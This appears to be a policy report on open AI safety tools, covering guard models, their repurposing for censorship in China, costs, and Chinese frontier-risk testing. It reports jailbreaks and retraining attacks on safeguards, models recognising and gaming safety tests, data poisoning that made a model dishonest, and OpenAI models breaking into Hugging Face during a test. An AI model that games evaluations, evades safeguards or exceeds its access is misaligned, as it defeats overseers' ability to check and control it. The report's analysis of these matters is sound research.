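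The quickest solution is to keep the foreign guard and add a layer for the missing categories. Every company following the standard needs a keyword library anyway, and DeepSeek already combines one with a general model given written instructions. Llama Guard could handle violence, self-harm and weapons alongside such a filter, but it isn't an especially strong candidate. In Meta's own tests, Llama Guard 4 caught 69% of harmful replies in English and 43% in seven other languages, none of them Chinese. Nvidia's *llama-3.1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* describes an American guard that supports Mandarin and uses Nvidia's own 23 categories.

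CHILLGuard shows that retraining gives better results, but its developers started from Alibaba's general-purpose Qwen3 rather than Llama Guard. They did use other foreign models and data. They had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro expand their list of search keywords and an uncensored version of Meta's Llama 3.1 write the hardest prompts, and they trained on the Chinese part of PolyGuard's data. Llama Guard served only as a baseline. Other companies can't simply put CHILLGuard into a product, because its licence forbids commercial use.

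For a company that serves only China, the most attractive choice is probably to replace Llama Guard with Qwen3Guard, which is free for commercial use and handles Chinese political material far better. However, none of Qwen3Guard's nine categories covers trade secrets, unfair competition or unhelpful advice. A company that also sells abroad has more reason to keep Llama Guard, because it could use Qwen3Guard in China and Llama Guard for customers elsewhere.

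In all three cases, the foreign contribution is most useful where the two lists overlap. A Chinese company can use American data on self-harm or fraud with little change. It also benefits from Llama Guard's weapons category, which its own regulator's list doesn't include.

### Guards that read the policy

Developers can also publish a safety classifier without a fixed definition of harm. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-safeguard judges text against a policy that the adopter writes. Meta's Llama Guard offers a simpler version of this by letting adopters replace its harm categories. A company in Shanghai could then apply China's list of 31 risks and a company in Chicago could apply its own rules, both with the same model. A government could also use this feature for censorship.

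The main difficulty is that a policy doesn't contain the knowledge needed to apply it. A guard may interpret the phrase "harm the national image" correctly and still miss a nickname for a leader or a date that stands for a banned event. Chinese companies have to update their keyword lists every week because such expressions keep changing. In its documentation, Meta acknowledges a similar weakness in Llama Guard 4, which may lack the up-to-date facts needed to judge defamation, intellectual property and elections properly.

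Companies must also turn the law into usable instructions, because the standard requires them to write their own procedures for recognising each of the 31 risks. One of these risks is "other content prohibited by laws and administrative regulations", which no model can apply without being told what those laws prohibit.

A long policy also takes more computing power. At 100 words per risk, the Chinese list would run to 3,100 words, or about 4,000 tokens in English. If a typical message had 50 tokens, the guard would process 80 times as much policy as message. Software can avoid much of this computation by storing the processed policy and reusing it. But a guard that writes out its reasoning before every label is still slower than one that answers in a single word.

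The evidence that such guards can follow unfamiliar rules comes only from fairly small changes to the rules. Llama Guard adapted well to OpenAI's categories, but these resemble Meta's, and Nvidia's guard had mixed results with custom policies. A good test would be to put the 31 Chinese definitions into the prompts of Llama Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard and run both on CHILLGuard's test data. If their scores rose close to CHILLGuard's, a Chinese company could adopt a foreign guard by writing a policy, but if they stayed low, it would still need Chinese training data.

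According to *AILuminate Multimodal*, MLCommons is adapting its 12 categories to each region of the Asia-Pacific instead of only translating them, and native speakers are checking the new prompts. The languages include Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese, but its work in Chinese is still limited.

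## Open safety tools used for censorship or attack

A company in Shanghai can use a guard model to apply its own rules, and a government can use the same model to search for dissent. Publishing such a model probably helps censors little, because they already have ordinary open models, commercial filters and decades of practice. Publishing tests of dangerous abilities is riskier, but publishers can release part of a test and keep the rest private.

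### From harm categories to banned opinions

Repurposing a guard model can take as little as a few lines of text. *Verdict Without the Rule* (2026) used Llama Guard 3 to judge whether a described situation broke a regulation. The model's standard input template has 14 fixed harm categories and no field for other rules, so the researchers wrote the input themselves. They kept the layout the model had learned in training, put one regulation in place of the categories, and read "safe" as compliant and "unsafe" as non-compliant.

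A censor could put a ban on criticising the head of state in the same place. As Inan and colleagues explain, Llama Guard can check for a single category and give a probability for it, so an agency could rank posts by that score and have staff read the highest-scoring ones. Newer guards make it easier to change the rules. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a guard with more than 80 built-in types of risk, which its operator can narrow, expand or replace with new rules each time it runs. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes using a language model to rewrite safe texts so that each breaks one specific rule. Training on pairs of original and rewritten texts teaches the guard to distinguish similar categories, including ones it hasn't seen before. Banks and schools also need this flexibility.

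But writing a new rule doesn't make the filter accurate. According to *DynaGuard* (2025), which presents another guard model that lets users write their own policies, Llama Guard adapts poorly to subjects far from toxic language. A censor could retrain it without much computing power. Meta trained the original on about 10,500 labelled examples, using one machine with eight GPUs.

Good examples of dissent are harder to get. Law (2026), in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, calls this the "authoritarian data problem" because people who fear punishment stay silent or use puns and coded language, leaving little data to train a filter. Posts from X or Facebook only partly help, because people write about politics differently there. Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist, has reason to hope that censorship will fail, but Chinese companies' continued hiring of human reviewers supports the argument.

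### Documented cases

Much of the public evidence about which models Chinese surveillance workers use comes from OpenAI, which bans people who misuse ChatGPT and publishes some of what they asked for. OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) describes users, probably Chinese, who were working on a tool to monitor X, Telegram and other foreign platforms. According to their sales material, the tool looked for calls to join human-rights protests and passed its findings to the Chinese authorities. One user asked ChatGPT to debug the tool's code. The model that appeared most often in the code for the analysis was the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, an ordinary chat model. OpenAI couldn't tell whether anyone had deployed the tool.

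A year later, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had ChatGPT polish reports on "cyber special operations", campaigns to harass and silence critics in China and abroad. One report claimed 300 operators worked on them in a single province. Another claimed teams there had experimented with DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5 and YOLOv8, a model that finds objects in images. OpenAI matched some of the campaigns to real posts but could not confirm which models the teams had used.

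OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a user who asked ChatGPT to design a system that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", analyse their videos and send alerts. ChatGPT gave general advice about storing data but none about collecting it.

A leaked dataset shows censorship work more directly. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) reports that the dataset is 300 gigabytes and includes 133,000 pieces of content, along with prompts for classifying and ranking sensitive material with a language model. The prompts serve much the same purpose as a guard model's category list, but nobody seems to have identified the model that received them.

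Large Chinese companies also sell ready-made filters. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes moderation platforms that Tencent and Baidu offer to other firms. Baidu's platform runs on its Ernie models, and customers can install it on their own servers. A small Chinese website can therefore buy a filter that already follows the government's rules instead of adapting Llama Guard.

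None of these cases is known to involve a released safety tool. When the model is identified, it is an ordinary open model or a company's own model. But OpenAI sees only people who use ChatGPT, so it would not notice someone who downloads a guard model and runs it privately.

The closest thing to an exception is CHILLGuard, which covers the whole Chinese risk list, including subversion, and was trained partly on PolyGuard's published data. A released safety dataset has therefore helped to build a filter that covers political speech, though it probably helped only a little, since CHILLGuard's developers also gathered a lot of their own data.

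CHILLGuard also shows why a publisher can't easily support safety in China without supporting censorship. A single classifier can enforce the rule on subversion as well as the rules on privacy and trade secrets. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026) calls China's whole framework for governing AI "an instrument of political control", but that description fits the rule on subversion and not the other two.

### What censors can do without a guard model

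China had effective filters long before language models. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2026) traces them to the national firewall of the late 1990s. By 2006 researchers were studying how the firewall cut connections when it detected a banned word, and in 2016 others found that WeChat also blocked combinations of words. Officials also gave platforms detailed orders. HRIC's *Digital Rights Report* (2026) mentions 718 leaked directives that the video platform LeTV received between 2017 and 2020.

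Chinese chatbots still relied on similar methods in March 2025, when Ablove and colleagues tested five of them. They wrote 80 sensitive questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, asked each version five times, and decrypted the traffic between their browser and the service. Baidu's chatbot blocked 186 of the 240 versions at least once, while ByteDance's Doubao blocked only 14. Four services blocked the same questions at the input stage every time, as a fixed rule would. Blocks on replies were erratic, with only 29 of 349 cases recurring in all five runs, partly because the model wrote a different reply each time.

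These filters also acted late. When the researchers asked Qwen who leads China, the full answer reached their computer before the website replaced it with an error message. A safety tool that checks text as the model generates it could block such a reply sooner and so make censorship more effective. Alibaba released such a tool, Qwen3Guard-Stream, later that year, and had no American one to copy.

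Someone who wants a filter that learns from examples doesn't need a guard model either. In *A Classification System Approach in Predicting Chinese Censorship*, Ze (2025) used logistic regression, a statistical method much older than language models, to predict which Weibo posts censors would remove. For *Revealing Hidden Mechanisms of Cross-Country Content Moderation with Natural Language Processing* (2025), researchers trained small open models to predict which posts had been censored in Germany, France, India, Turkey and Russia. Both papers study censorship, but a censor could use the same techniques.

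A developer can also build political limits into a chat model. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia with questions about political figures. Models from all three places refused some questions or left out important facts, mostly in ways that suited the developer's home audience.

These limits can survive when developers abroad adapt the model. *Exporting Ideologies via AI?* (Ito and Takaguchi, 2025) tested 25 open models on 300 politically sensitive questions. The Chinese models refused or hedged on 40.7% of the questions, compared with 11.7% for four Japanese models built on Alibaba's Qwen and 5.8% for four of Meta's Llama models. The study detected refusals by searching for set phrases, so it would have missed fluent but misleading answers.

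#### Where a better filter would matter

The harm a published tool adds is the difference between what a censor can do with it and with the best alternative. In China, much of that difference would be in labour. Ryan and colleagues examined about 100 advertisements for content reviewers from 2025 and found that the most common pay was 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month (about $420 to $840). Employers wanted people with political judgement and expected them to report the AI system's mistakes so that engineers could improve it.

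Suppose a platform receives 100 million posts a day, nearly all harmless, and each reviewer can check 2,000. If the filter wrongly flags 2% of the harmless posts, it creates about 2 million false alarms, enough to occupy 1,000 reviewers. Halving the error rate would free 500 of them and save 1.5 to 3 million yuan a month. A published guard could save that much only if it beat the platform's existing filter. Llama Guard 4 is unlikely to do so, because it did badly on Alibaba's political test.

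Ryan and colleagues report that DeepSeek and most other commercial models handle Uyghur and Tibetan too poorly for reliable monitoring. The Chinese state is funding a national laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing to develop language models in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, partly to monitor public opinion. A published safety dataset in Uyghur could therefore help a censor more than another English one would, but Uyghur speakers also need protection from fraud and abuse.

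### Attacks on safeguards

Published defences and safety datasets can also help people who want to defeat or reverse them.

Keeping safety tools secret also hinders outside defenders, who can't examine a guard they can't run. For example, Lenin and colleagues could improve on Qwen3Guard-Stream's rule for raising a flag because Alibaba had published it.

The added harm from publishing guards falls mainly on hosted services, because a person who runs an open-weight model privately can leave out the guard whether or not it is secret. A hosted service can benefit from published research and still keep its own thresholds and latest retraining private.

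### Training on a test of dangerous abilities

A developer could train a model on a test of hacking or weapons knowledge to improve the ability the test was written to detect. Outsiders would struggle to prove this, because developers rarely publish a full list of the tasks they train on.

GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by much more on CAISI's private programming test than on a public one. Training on the public test could explain part of the difference, but the two tests involved different work, and neither measured a dangerous ability.

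Publishers could check more directly by writing all the questions together and releasing a random half. A model that does much better on the public half has probably trained on it. With 500 questions in each half and scores near 50%, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.25/500 + 0.25/500) ≈ 0.032,

or 3.2 percentage points. Chance alone would then produce a gap of more than about 6 points only one time in twenty.

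How much a developer gains from training a model on an open safety test depends on the test. Multiple-choice questions mostly teach the model their answers. Tasks that a program can score are more useful, because the developer can reward the model for each success and let it try again. For hacking, the added harm is probably modest, since security contests have published exercises of this kind for years. Biology is more worrying, because good questions can take specialist knowledge to write and the answer key may itself contain dangerous information.

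Governments can also misuse a safety test by adding political obedience to what it measures. In August 2024, a Chinese standards institute and Fudan University published 2,100 questions for testing language models, 700 of them on "socialist core values". Developers could train models to give the approved answers, but Ito and Takaguchi note that this wouldn't be enough, because the collection leaves out the most sensitive subjects, such as the Tiananmen Square massacre and the names of China's leaders.

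Publishing the questions also helped people who study censorship. Ito and Takaguchi took their 300 questions from this collection. Similarly, China Media Project's *Alibaba's AI Bias Problem* (2025) tested a Qwen model by asking whether negative foreign opinion of China is a national security risk, a question based on red-teaming prompts that China's internet regulator apparently endorses.

### Publishing in stages or in part

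Publishers have options between full release and secrecy, such as a staged release, in which a few trusted testers get the tool first and everyone else gets it after the publisher has fixed the worst flaws. Security researchers do something similar when they tell a software company about a weakness and give it time, often 90 days, to repair it before they publish. Staging gives publishers time but can't limit who eventually gets the tool.

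Withholding part of a test, as MLCommons does with its official questions, gives lasting protection. Vetted access goes further by limiting the tool to people whose identity and purpose the publisher has checked.

The table matches these options to the risk that each kind of tool adds.

| Tool | Harm added by full release | Suitable release |
|---|---|---|
| General guard model | Small, since ordinary models and commercial filters can do the same job | Open, after a short period of testing |
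| Safety data in a closely monitored minority language | Possibly larger, since the alternatives are weak | Vetted access |
| Test software without dangerous tasks | Very small | Open |
| Hacking tasks with automatic scoring | Modest | A public practice set, with the rest withheld |
| Weapons questions with answers | Potentially large | Vetted access, with only methods and scores made public |

A withheld test can still reveal risks in a rival's models. CAISI downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 and ran its private programming test on the model without giving Z.ai the questions. But Z.ai had already released the model, so it could not have used that test to decide whether to release it.

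Vetting has a similar drawback, since it tends to exclude the developers that publishers know least about. Many of them are in China, where some applicants have already had trouble getting Meta's gated models. A tool can also lose the export-control exemption for published software if its publisher chooses who may download it. These drawbacks are acceptable for a weapons test, but vetting users of an ordinary guard model would keep out many legitimate users and hardly hinder a censor.

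## Whether the tools address catastrophic risk at the developers that matter most

Open safety tools can measure many of the risks of a very capable model, but they do little to prevent them. The leading companies don't share their strongest filters for blocking help with weapons, and a filter can't protect a model that people can download and run without it. Chinese developers could have used free tests for catastrophic risk for years, but until autumn 2026 most of them published no evidence that they had.

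### What is open and what stays private

Most open guard models screen for everyday harmful content. A guard with a weapons category, such as Llama Guard 4, will usually flag a plain request for a nerve-agent recipe. It is much less likely to flag an attacker who asks separately about equipment, growth conditions and storage, since a student might ask any of those questions.

Leading companies build narrower filters for catastrophic risks. Sharma, Tong and colleagues described Anthropic's in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). They wrote a list of permitted and forbidden content, had language models generate examples of each, and used the examples to train one classifier for prompts and another for replies. Of 10,000 generated jailbreak attempts, 86% succeeded against an unprotected Claude model and 4.4% against the protected one. The classifiers increased refusals of ordinary requests by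 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. Anthropic published the method but not the classifiers. A rival can repeat the procedure, but it needs its own experts to decide which answers about pathogens are dangerous.

Testers also withhold their most sensitive questions. The American security company Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, and publishes only the results. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons as 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If p is that chance and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

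1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

An attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once after about 50 attempts on the OpenAI model and 12 on Google's. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent, which real ones aren't, but it shows why providers also need to detect and ban users who keep trying. That takes logs, staff and control over accounts, which a developer doesn't get by downloading a safety tool.

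Companies also need to watch their own use of AI. OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during an internal test, so a filter on customers' conversations would not have detected them. To catch such behaviour, a company has to record what its agents do, limit their access and be able to stop them quickly. Researchers can practise designing monitors with ControlArena, an open library from the UK AI Security Institute, but each company still has to connect a monitor to its own systems.

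| Risk | Openly available | Usually private |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Guards with a weapons category; tests of knowledge and refusals | Specialised classifiers; the most dangerous test questions |
| Cyberattack | Hacking exercises; red-teaming programs | Some of the hardest tests; systems for spotting abusive accounts |
| Loss of control | Automated auditors; honesty tests; autoencoders for a few models | Monitoring of a company's own agents; tests of unreleased models |

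### Safeguards that survive the release of the weights

Anyone who runs downloaded weights can leave out the guard and retrain the model to stop refusing, and sometimes a prompt is enough to get past the refusals. The American non-profit FAR.AI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and warned in *Security Stress Test* that attackers could reuse one fixed piece of text across many harmful requests. DeepSeek can block that text on its own service but not on copies running elsewhere.

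A developer that intends to publish its weights can instead keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by filtering the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, is the main open study of this approach. The researchers used a keyword list to flag documents that might bear on biological threats, then a small classifier to select which of those to remove. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on the filtered text and some on the full collection. The models trained on filtered text showed much less knowledge of biological threats and performed as well as the others on unrelated tasks.

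The team then tried to put the knowledge back. The filtered models held up well against as many as 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. Using the usual estimate of 6 × parameters × tokens, that attack takes

6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations,

or about nine hours on one H100 chip running at 40% of its top speed. So the attacks were cheap in computing, and a government could afford far larger ones. Collecting that much specialist text would be a greater obstacle for a small group.

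The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or retrieved by a search tool. This is a serious limitation now that agents routinely read the web. Leading Chinese models have more than a hundred times as many parameters as the filtered models, and larger models may learn more from the few dangerous documents that a filter misses.

In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov, Cloud and colleagues addressed the problem of dangerous documents that filters miss. During training, they let text labelled as dangerous change only a reserved part of the model, which they later deleted. What the model learned from unlabelled dangerous text tended to end up in that part too. When they used the method to remove biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia, it worked better than filtering if some labels were wrong. An attacker needed seven times as many retraining steps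 to restore the knowledge as they did after an earlier method that makes a finished model forget.

Hacking is a harder case for both methods. Attackers find software flaws in much the same way as the programmers who repair them, so removing everything useful to an attacker would make a model worse at coding, an ability on which AI companies compete.

Developers have to filter training data before the most expensive stage of training, so a firm that adapts someone else's model cannot do it later. But every adapted version of a model trained on filtered data starts without the removed knowledge. If Alibaba or DeepSeek adopted a published filter for biology, it would protect thousands of products built on their models by companies that had never heard of the filter.

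### China's risk framework and its tests

China has produced its own open work on catastrophic risk. In July 2025, AI Frontiers reports, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks. It covers how to identify risks, set thresholds, analyse, evaluate and reduce the risks, and govern the whole process. The framework uses a "yellow line" for early warnings that call for stronger precautions and controlled deployment, and a "red line" for dangers that should halt development or deployment.

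The accompanying test report covered about 20 Chinese and Western models. Clark (2025) observed in *Import AI 422* that its findings resembled those of Western laboratories. No model crossed a red line, and none reached the yellow line for hacking or for uncontrolled AI research. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and the laboratory could not rule out that most had also crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks.

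In February 2026, Liu, Yu and colleagues published a new edition, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which updated the results for five of the seven risk areas: hacking, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. It did not update the results for biological and chemical risks. The team tested 13 models, eight Chinese and five American, but their table of models includes none from DeepSeek.

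To test hacking, the team reused CyBench, an open collection of security-contest exercises from Stanford University. The models could solve easy and medium exercises but failed at those that required long planning, and they rarely recovered from their errors. The team also extended its own test, PACEbench, to 32 simulated environments. In a study of deception, replacing 1 to 5% of a model's training examples with bad ones made it dishonest on other subjects. Safety reminders in the instructions gave agents only superficial protection against picking up unsafe habits as they worked.

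#### Concordia's monitoring platform

Concordia AI also runs a platform that tracks models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. It covers hacking, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. In each area, the platform scores how capable a model is of causing harm and how safely it behaves, and assigns it a Risk Index. In its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, Concordia AI found that the highest index had risen over the previous year by 31% for hacking, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control.

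The platform depends heavily on published tests, most of them American.

| Test | Main origin | What it measures | Result in the first report |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Cyber | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | Knowledge useful for hacking | Top score rose from 68.9 to 88.0 |
| CyberSecEval 2 | Meta | Exploiting software flaws | Top score rose from 55.4 to 91.7 |
| CyBench | Stanford University | Security-contest exercises | Top score rose from 25 to 40 |
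| SciKnowEval | Zhejiang University | Refusing harmful biology questions | 40% of models refused more than 80% |
| SOSBench-Bio | University of Washington | Refusing harmful biology questions | 15% of models refused more than 80% |
| StrongReject | University of California, Berkeley | Resistance to 31 jailbreak methods | 40% of models scored above 80 |
| MASK | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | Honesty | Four models scored above 80 |

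This is the clearest case of open tools bringing American work on catastrophic risk to China. Concordia could score every developer's models without asking developers to take part or needing access to private tests.

The scores need careful interpretation, though. Concordia found open-weight and closed models about equally safe overall, except on biology, where open-weight models scored lower. Even with equal scores, open-weight models pose more danger because users can remove their refusals. The two biology tests also produce very different refusal rates.

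According to Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China, the platform's May 2026 report showed that safeguards against misuse were improving while loss-of-control safety had stagnated. The August update found that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia launched version 2.0 of the platform in July, so a change of method may account for part of the increase. Even so, both updates suggest that developers find it easier to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests than to make it reliably controllable.

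Other Chinese testers are moving in the same direction. In February 2026, CAICT, a government research academy, added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields to its safety benchmark, according to AI Safety in China. ChinAI reports that companies could register for CAICT's June and July tests and receive certificates. Because the tests are voluntary, a developer that expects a bad result can skip them.

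### The count of 857 releases

Only 3.6% of 857 model releases by nine Chinese companies came with a published safety report, according to SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California. Thorbecke (2026) cites the figure, by way of Reuters, in *The AI arms race has a new front*, a Bloomberg column. The count covers models released between 2021 and September 15, 2026 by Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026).

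SemiAnalysis found a published safety result that it could match to the specific model for 31 of the releases, which is the 3.6%. Only nine, or 1.1%, had such a result at or before launch, so Thorbecke's wording is a little generous to the companies. The firm found no safety disclosure for 813 releases. The remaining 13 presumably had some safety information but no result for the specific model.

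The nine companies averaged 95 releases each, so the total probably includes many small, specialised or outdated models that pose no catastrophic risk. The percentage counts every model equally, which makes it a poor measure of how companies treat their strongest systems. The companies may also have run tests without publishing the results, and the count includes no American developers for comparison.

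The shortage of results at launch is harder to excuse. DeepSeek published its safety evaluation of R1 months after releasing the model. An evaluation that late can inform users, but it can't warn the public before the weights are out. A good comparison of the two countries would check whether each company published results on weapons, hacking and loss of control before releasing its most capable model.

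### What DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu did in 2026

Leading Chinese companies began to disclose more in the second half of 2026. Besides Tencent's system card for Hy4, Thorbecke lists measures by DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu (Z.ai), each addressing a different part of the problem.

DeepSeek commissioned an outside organisation to assess whether V4 Pro could escape human control, which is a real step beyond testing for insults or political content. But DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April, and Thorbecke, writing in December, describes the assessment as recent, so it probably came too late to affect the original release.

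V4 Pro is also difficult to test. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the model's reasoning described a test scenario as probably fictional. Within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognising safety tests to recognising them nearly as often as American models do. This recognition weakens both closed and open tests.

Moonshot weakened its own product by reducing the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a skill that customers pay for. Willison (2026) noted at the launch that the model was about level with Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on Moonshot's own benchmarks. How long the reduction lasts depends on how Moonshot achieved it. If it mainly trained the model to refuse or fail at certain tasks, a modest amount of retraining may restore the skill. If it withheld the relevant material during training, recovery should take longer. Since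 the weights are public, outside testers could settle this by retraining a copy on hacking exercises and testing it on the simulated network that the earlier Kimi K3 had attacked from beginning to end.

Zhipu carried out security reviews before publishing the weights of GLM-5.3, and then published them in stages. Such a delay lets the developer correct misuse while it still controls every copy, and gives software companies time to repair flaws that the model can find. Zhipu had good reason to be careful, because its previous model had readily built exploits in CAISI's tests.

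Alibaba went further in one respect by keeping the stronger version of its newest flagship model closed. None of these measures required foreign software, and none is known to have resulted from a downloaded tool. Published tests probably mattered more by helping outsiders find the weaknesses, as Concordia did.

Publication could matter most for Zhipu. The company is on the US Entity List, so published filters, tests and papers are almost the only technical help with safety that American developers can readily offer it.

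### Missing tools and missing incentives

CyBench and WMDP have been free to use since 2024 and cost little to run compared with training a large model, so a lack of software can't explain most of the silence that SemiAnalysis found. According to AI Frontiers, none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments, a set of international safety promises from 2024, had fulfilled them by October 2025, and compliance elsewhere was patchy.

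Western companies show even more clearly that tools are not enough. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 AI companies with frontier safety frameworks, more than twice as many as a year earlier. Yet by the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous thresholds. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) notes that some of them made their promises depend on what competitors do. It gives no company more than a C− for existential safety, its category for the gravest risks. These companies have the best private safety tools in the world, but they lack a reason to slow down while others keep going, and another free classifier would not give them one.

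Chinese companies face a different mix of pressures. Government rules on content labelling and incident reporting gave them a stronger baseline than Western companies on some measures, according to reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). In September 2026, China added loss of control to its AI Safety Governance Framework, and officials have since announced plans for a law covering the whole life of an AI system. This pressure is a more plausible cause of the autumn's disclosures than any new tool, because the tests were already available.

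Uren (2026) adds a political motive in *Chipping Away at Chinese AI Risks*. Most Chinese AI regulation protects the Communist Party's control of information, but Uren expects regulation to restrict very capable open models too, because people will use them for hacking that embarrasses the party. Moonshot and Zhipu acted within months of that forecast. They may have been trying to avoid such restrictions or to reassure customers.

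Secret laboratories are the least likely to respond to public criticism. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes a hypothetical Chinese model with exceptional hacking ability that stays inside laboratories and ministries, so outsiders hear only rumours. A military laboratory in either country could build or adapt such a model without announcing it. Its engineers could download an open test or auditor as easily as anyone else, so a publisher can reach them even if no diplomat knows that the laboratory exists. Nobody outside would learn whether they used the tool or acted on the result.

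Military laboratories would also have reason to adopt some tools and not others. A commander wants a system that obeys authorised orders and cannot be hijacked, so a military laboratory has its own reason to test for deception and loss of control. The nuclear locks appealed to Soviet officers for much the same reason. But a laboratory that wants a model to attack foreign networks has no reason to use a filter that removes the model's knowledge of hacking.

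A lack of tools can still hold back a company that wants to act. A developer may be willing to protect its models against biological misuse but have no biologists to write the tests or label the training data. New publications could fill this gap, but it is also where publishers have the most reason to hesitate. They could release the software that filters training data without releasing the documents it removes. Even that carries some risk, because a classifier that recognises dangerous biology papers could also help someone collect them.

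## Small developers and developing countries

Small developers include universities and public bodies as well as start-ups. A health ministry, for example, might adapt an open-weight Qwen model to answer questions in Hausa. These developers can usually afford to run a guard model. They are more likely to lack one that works in their users' languages, and the staff to test it and act on its warnings.

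### What a guard costs to run

At two bytes per parameter, a guard model with 0.6 billion parameters takes up 1.2 gigabytes of memory and one with 8 billion takes up 16, plus some working memory. Both fit on an Nvidia A10G, a mid-range GPU with 24 gigabytes. In December 2025 Amazon rented out a machine with an A10G for $1.006 an hour, according to *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025). Running it all the time would cost about $734 a month.

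The delay depends on the hardware. On an H100, a much faster chip, the half-billion-parameter DuoGuard takes 16 milliseconds per request and Llama Guard 3 more than 57, as *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) reports. Few users would notice either. The A10G is slower because it has to read all the weights from memory for each token it writes, at about 600 gigabytes per second. The guards in *RealGuard* (2026) wrote about 15 tokens per verdict when they answered without reasoning first. At that length the minimum delays are

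15 × 1.2/600 = 0.03 seconds and 15 × 16/600 = 0.4 seconds.

| | 0.6 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1.2 GB | 16 GB |
| Minimum delay on an A10G | 0.03 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| Cost of a million requests, one at a time | $8 | $112 |
| Rent for a month | $734 | $734 |

Reading the message also takes GPU time, which raises these figures. An adopter can lower the cost by handling several requests together or, if it needs only "safe" or "unsafe", by stopping the guard after its first token. At low volumes, the GPU's rent matters more than the guard's speed, so a service with 10,000 requests a day pays about a quarter of a cent per request whichever guard it chooses.

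A developer can also do without a GPU. LightGBM, an older kind of classifier, costs $2.77 per million requests on an ordinary rented server. But when *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* paired it with a small language model, the F1 score was 0.91 on jailbreaks like those in the training data and only 0.48 to 0.57 on unfamiliar ones.

### Staff, labels and a policy

Skilled engineers can make a guard run much faster than it would with a simple installation. The guard in *Persona Guardrail* (2026) typically takes 19 to 25 milliseconds per request, and nine requests in ten finish within about 60 milliseconds. Its engineers stored the processed instructions for reuse, chose a model that uses only part of its weights for each token, and rejected overlong inputs before they reached the GPU. A two-person start-up may have nobody who can do this work.

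Labelled data costs more than hardware. For *SEA-Guard* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2026), 32 native speakers of South-East Asian languages each checked 100 training examples at $18 an hour. Assuming two minutes per example, the whole check would cost about $1,900. Labelling all 870,000 examples for a single language at the same rate would cost about $520,000, which is why the team had language models write and label the data.

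Without fluent speakers, a developer may not notice when such data is flawed. *HaloGuard 1.0*, a paper by an American team, describes using a language model to check whether translated prompts had kept their harmful intent. In a trial, the model rejected 29 of 30 Amharic translations that people had found accurate, so the team turned the check off for several African languages. An early version of the guard was trained on translations of harmful prompts but not of harmless ones. It learned to treat any non-Latin script as a sign of danger and flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today".

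An adopter also needs a policy that fits local conditions. In a project led by Google, 155 African doctors, teachers, lawyers, religious leaders and other experts wrote difficult questions for AI systems. One question was about a belief among young Nigerian smokers that their age protects them from harm. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to turn such questions into short policies of five to eight rules each. Language models then wrote conversations that obeyed or broke the rules, and Google Translate put them into ten African languages.

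### How well guards work in less-resourced languages

The table gives F1 scores from Abdullahi and colleagues. DeepSeek-V3.1 is a general-purpose model.

| Model | Everything in English | African-language conversation, English policy | Both in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 50 | 45 | 38 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 64 | 30 | 42 |
| PolyGuard (7B) | 58 | 61 | 61 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 97 | 85 | 78 |
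| gpt-oss-safeguard (120B) | 95 | 81 | 52 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (671B) | 98 | 83 | 81 |

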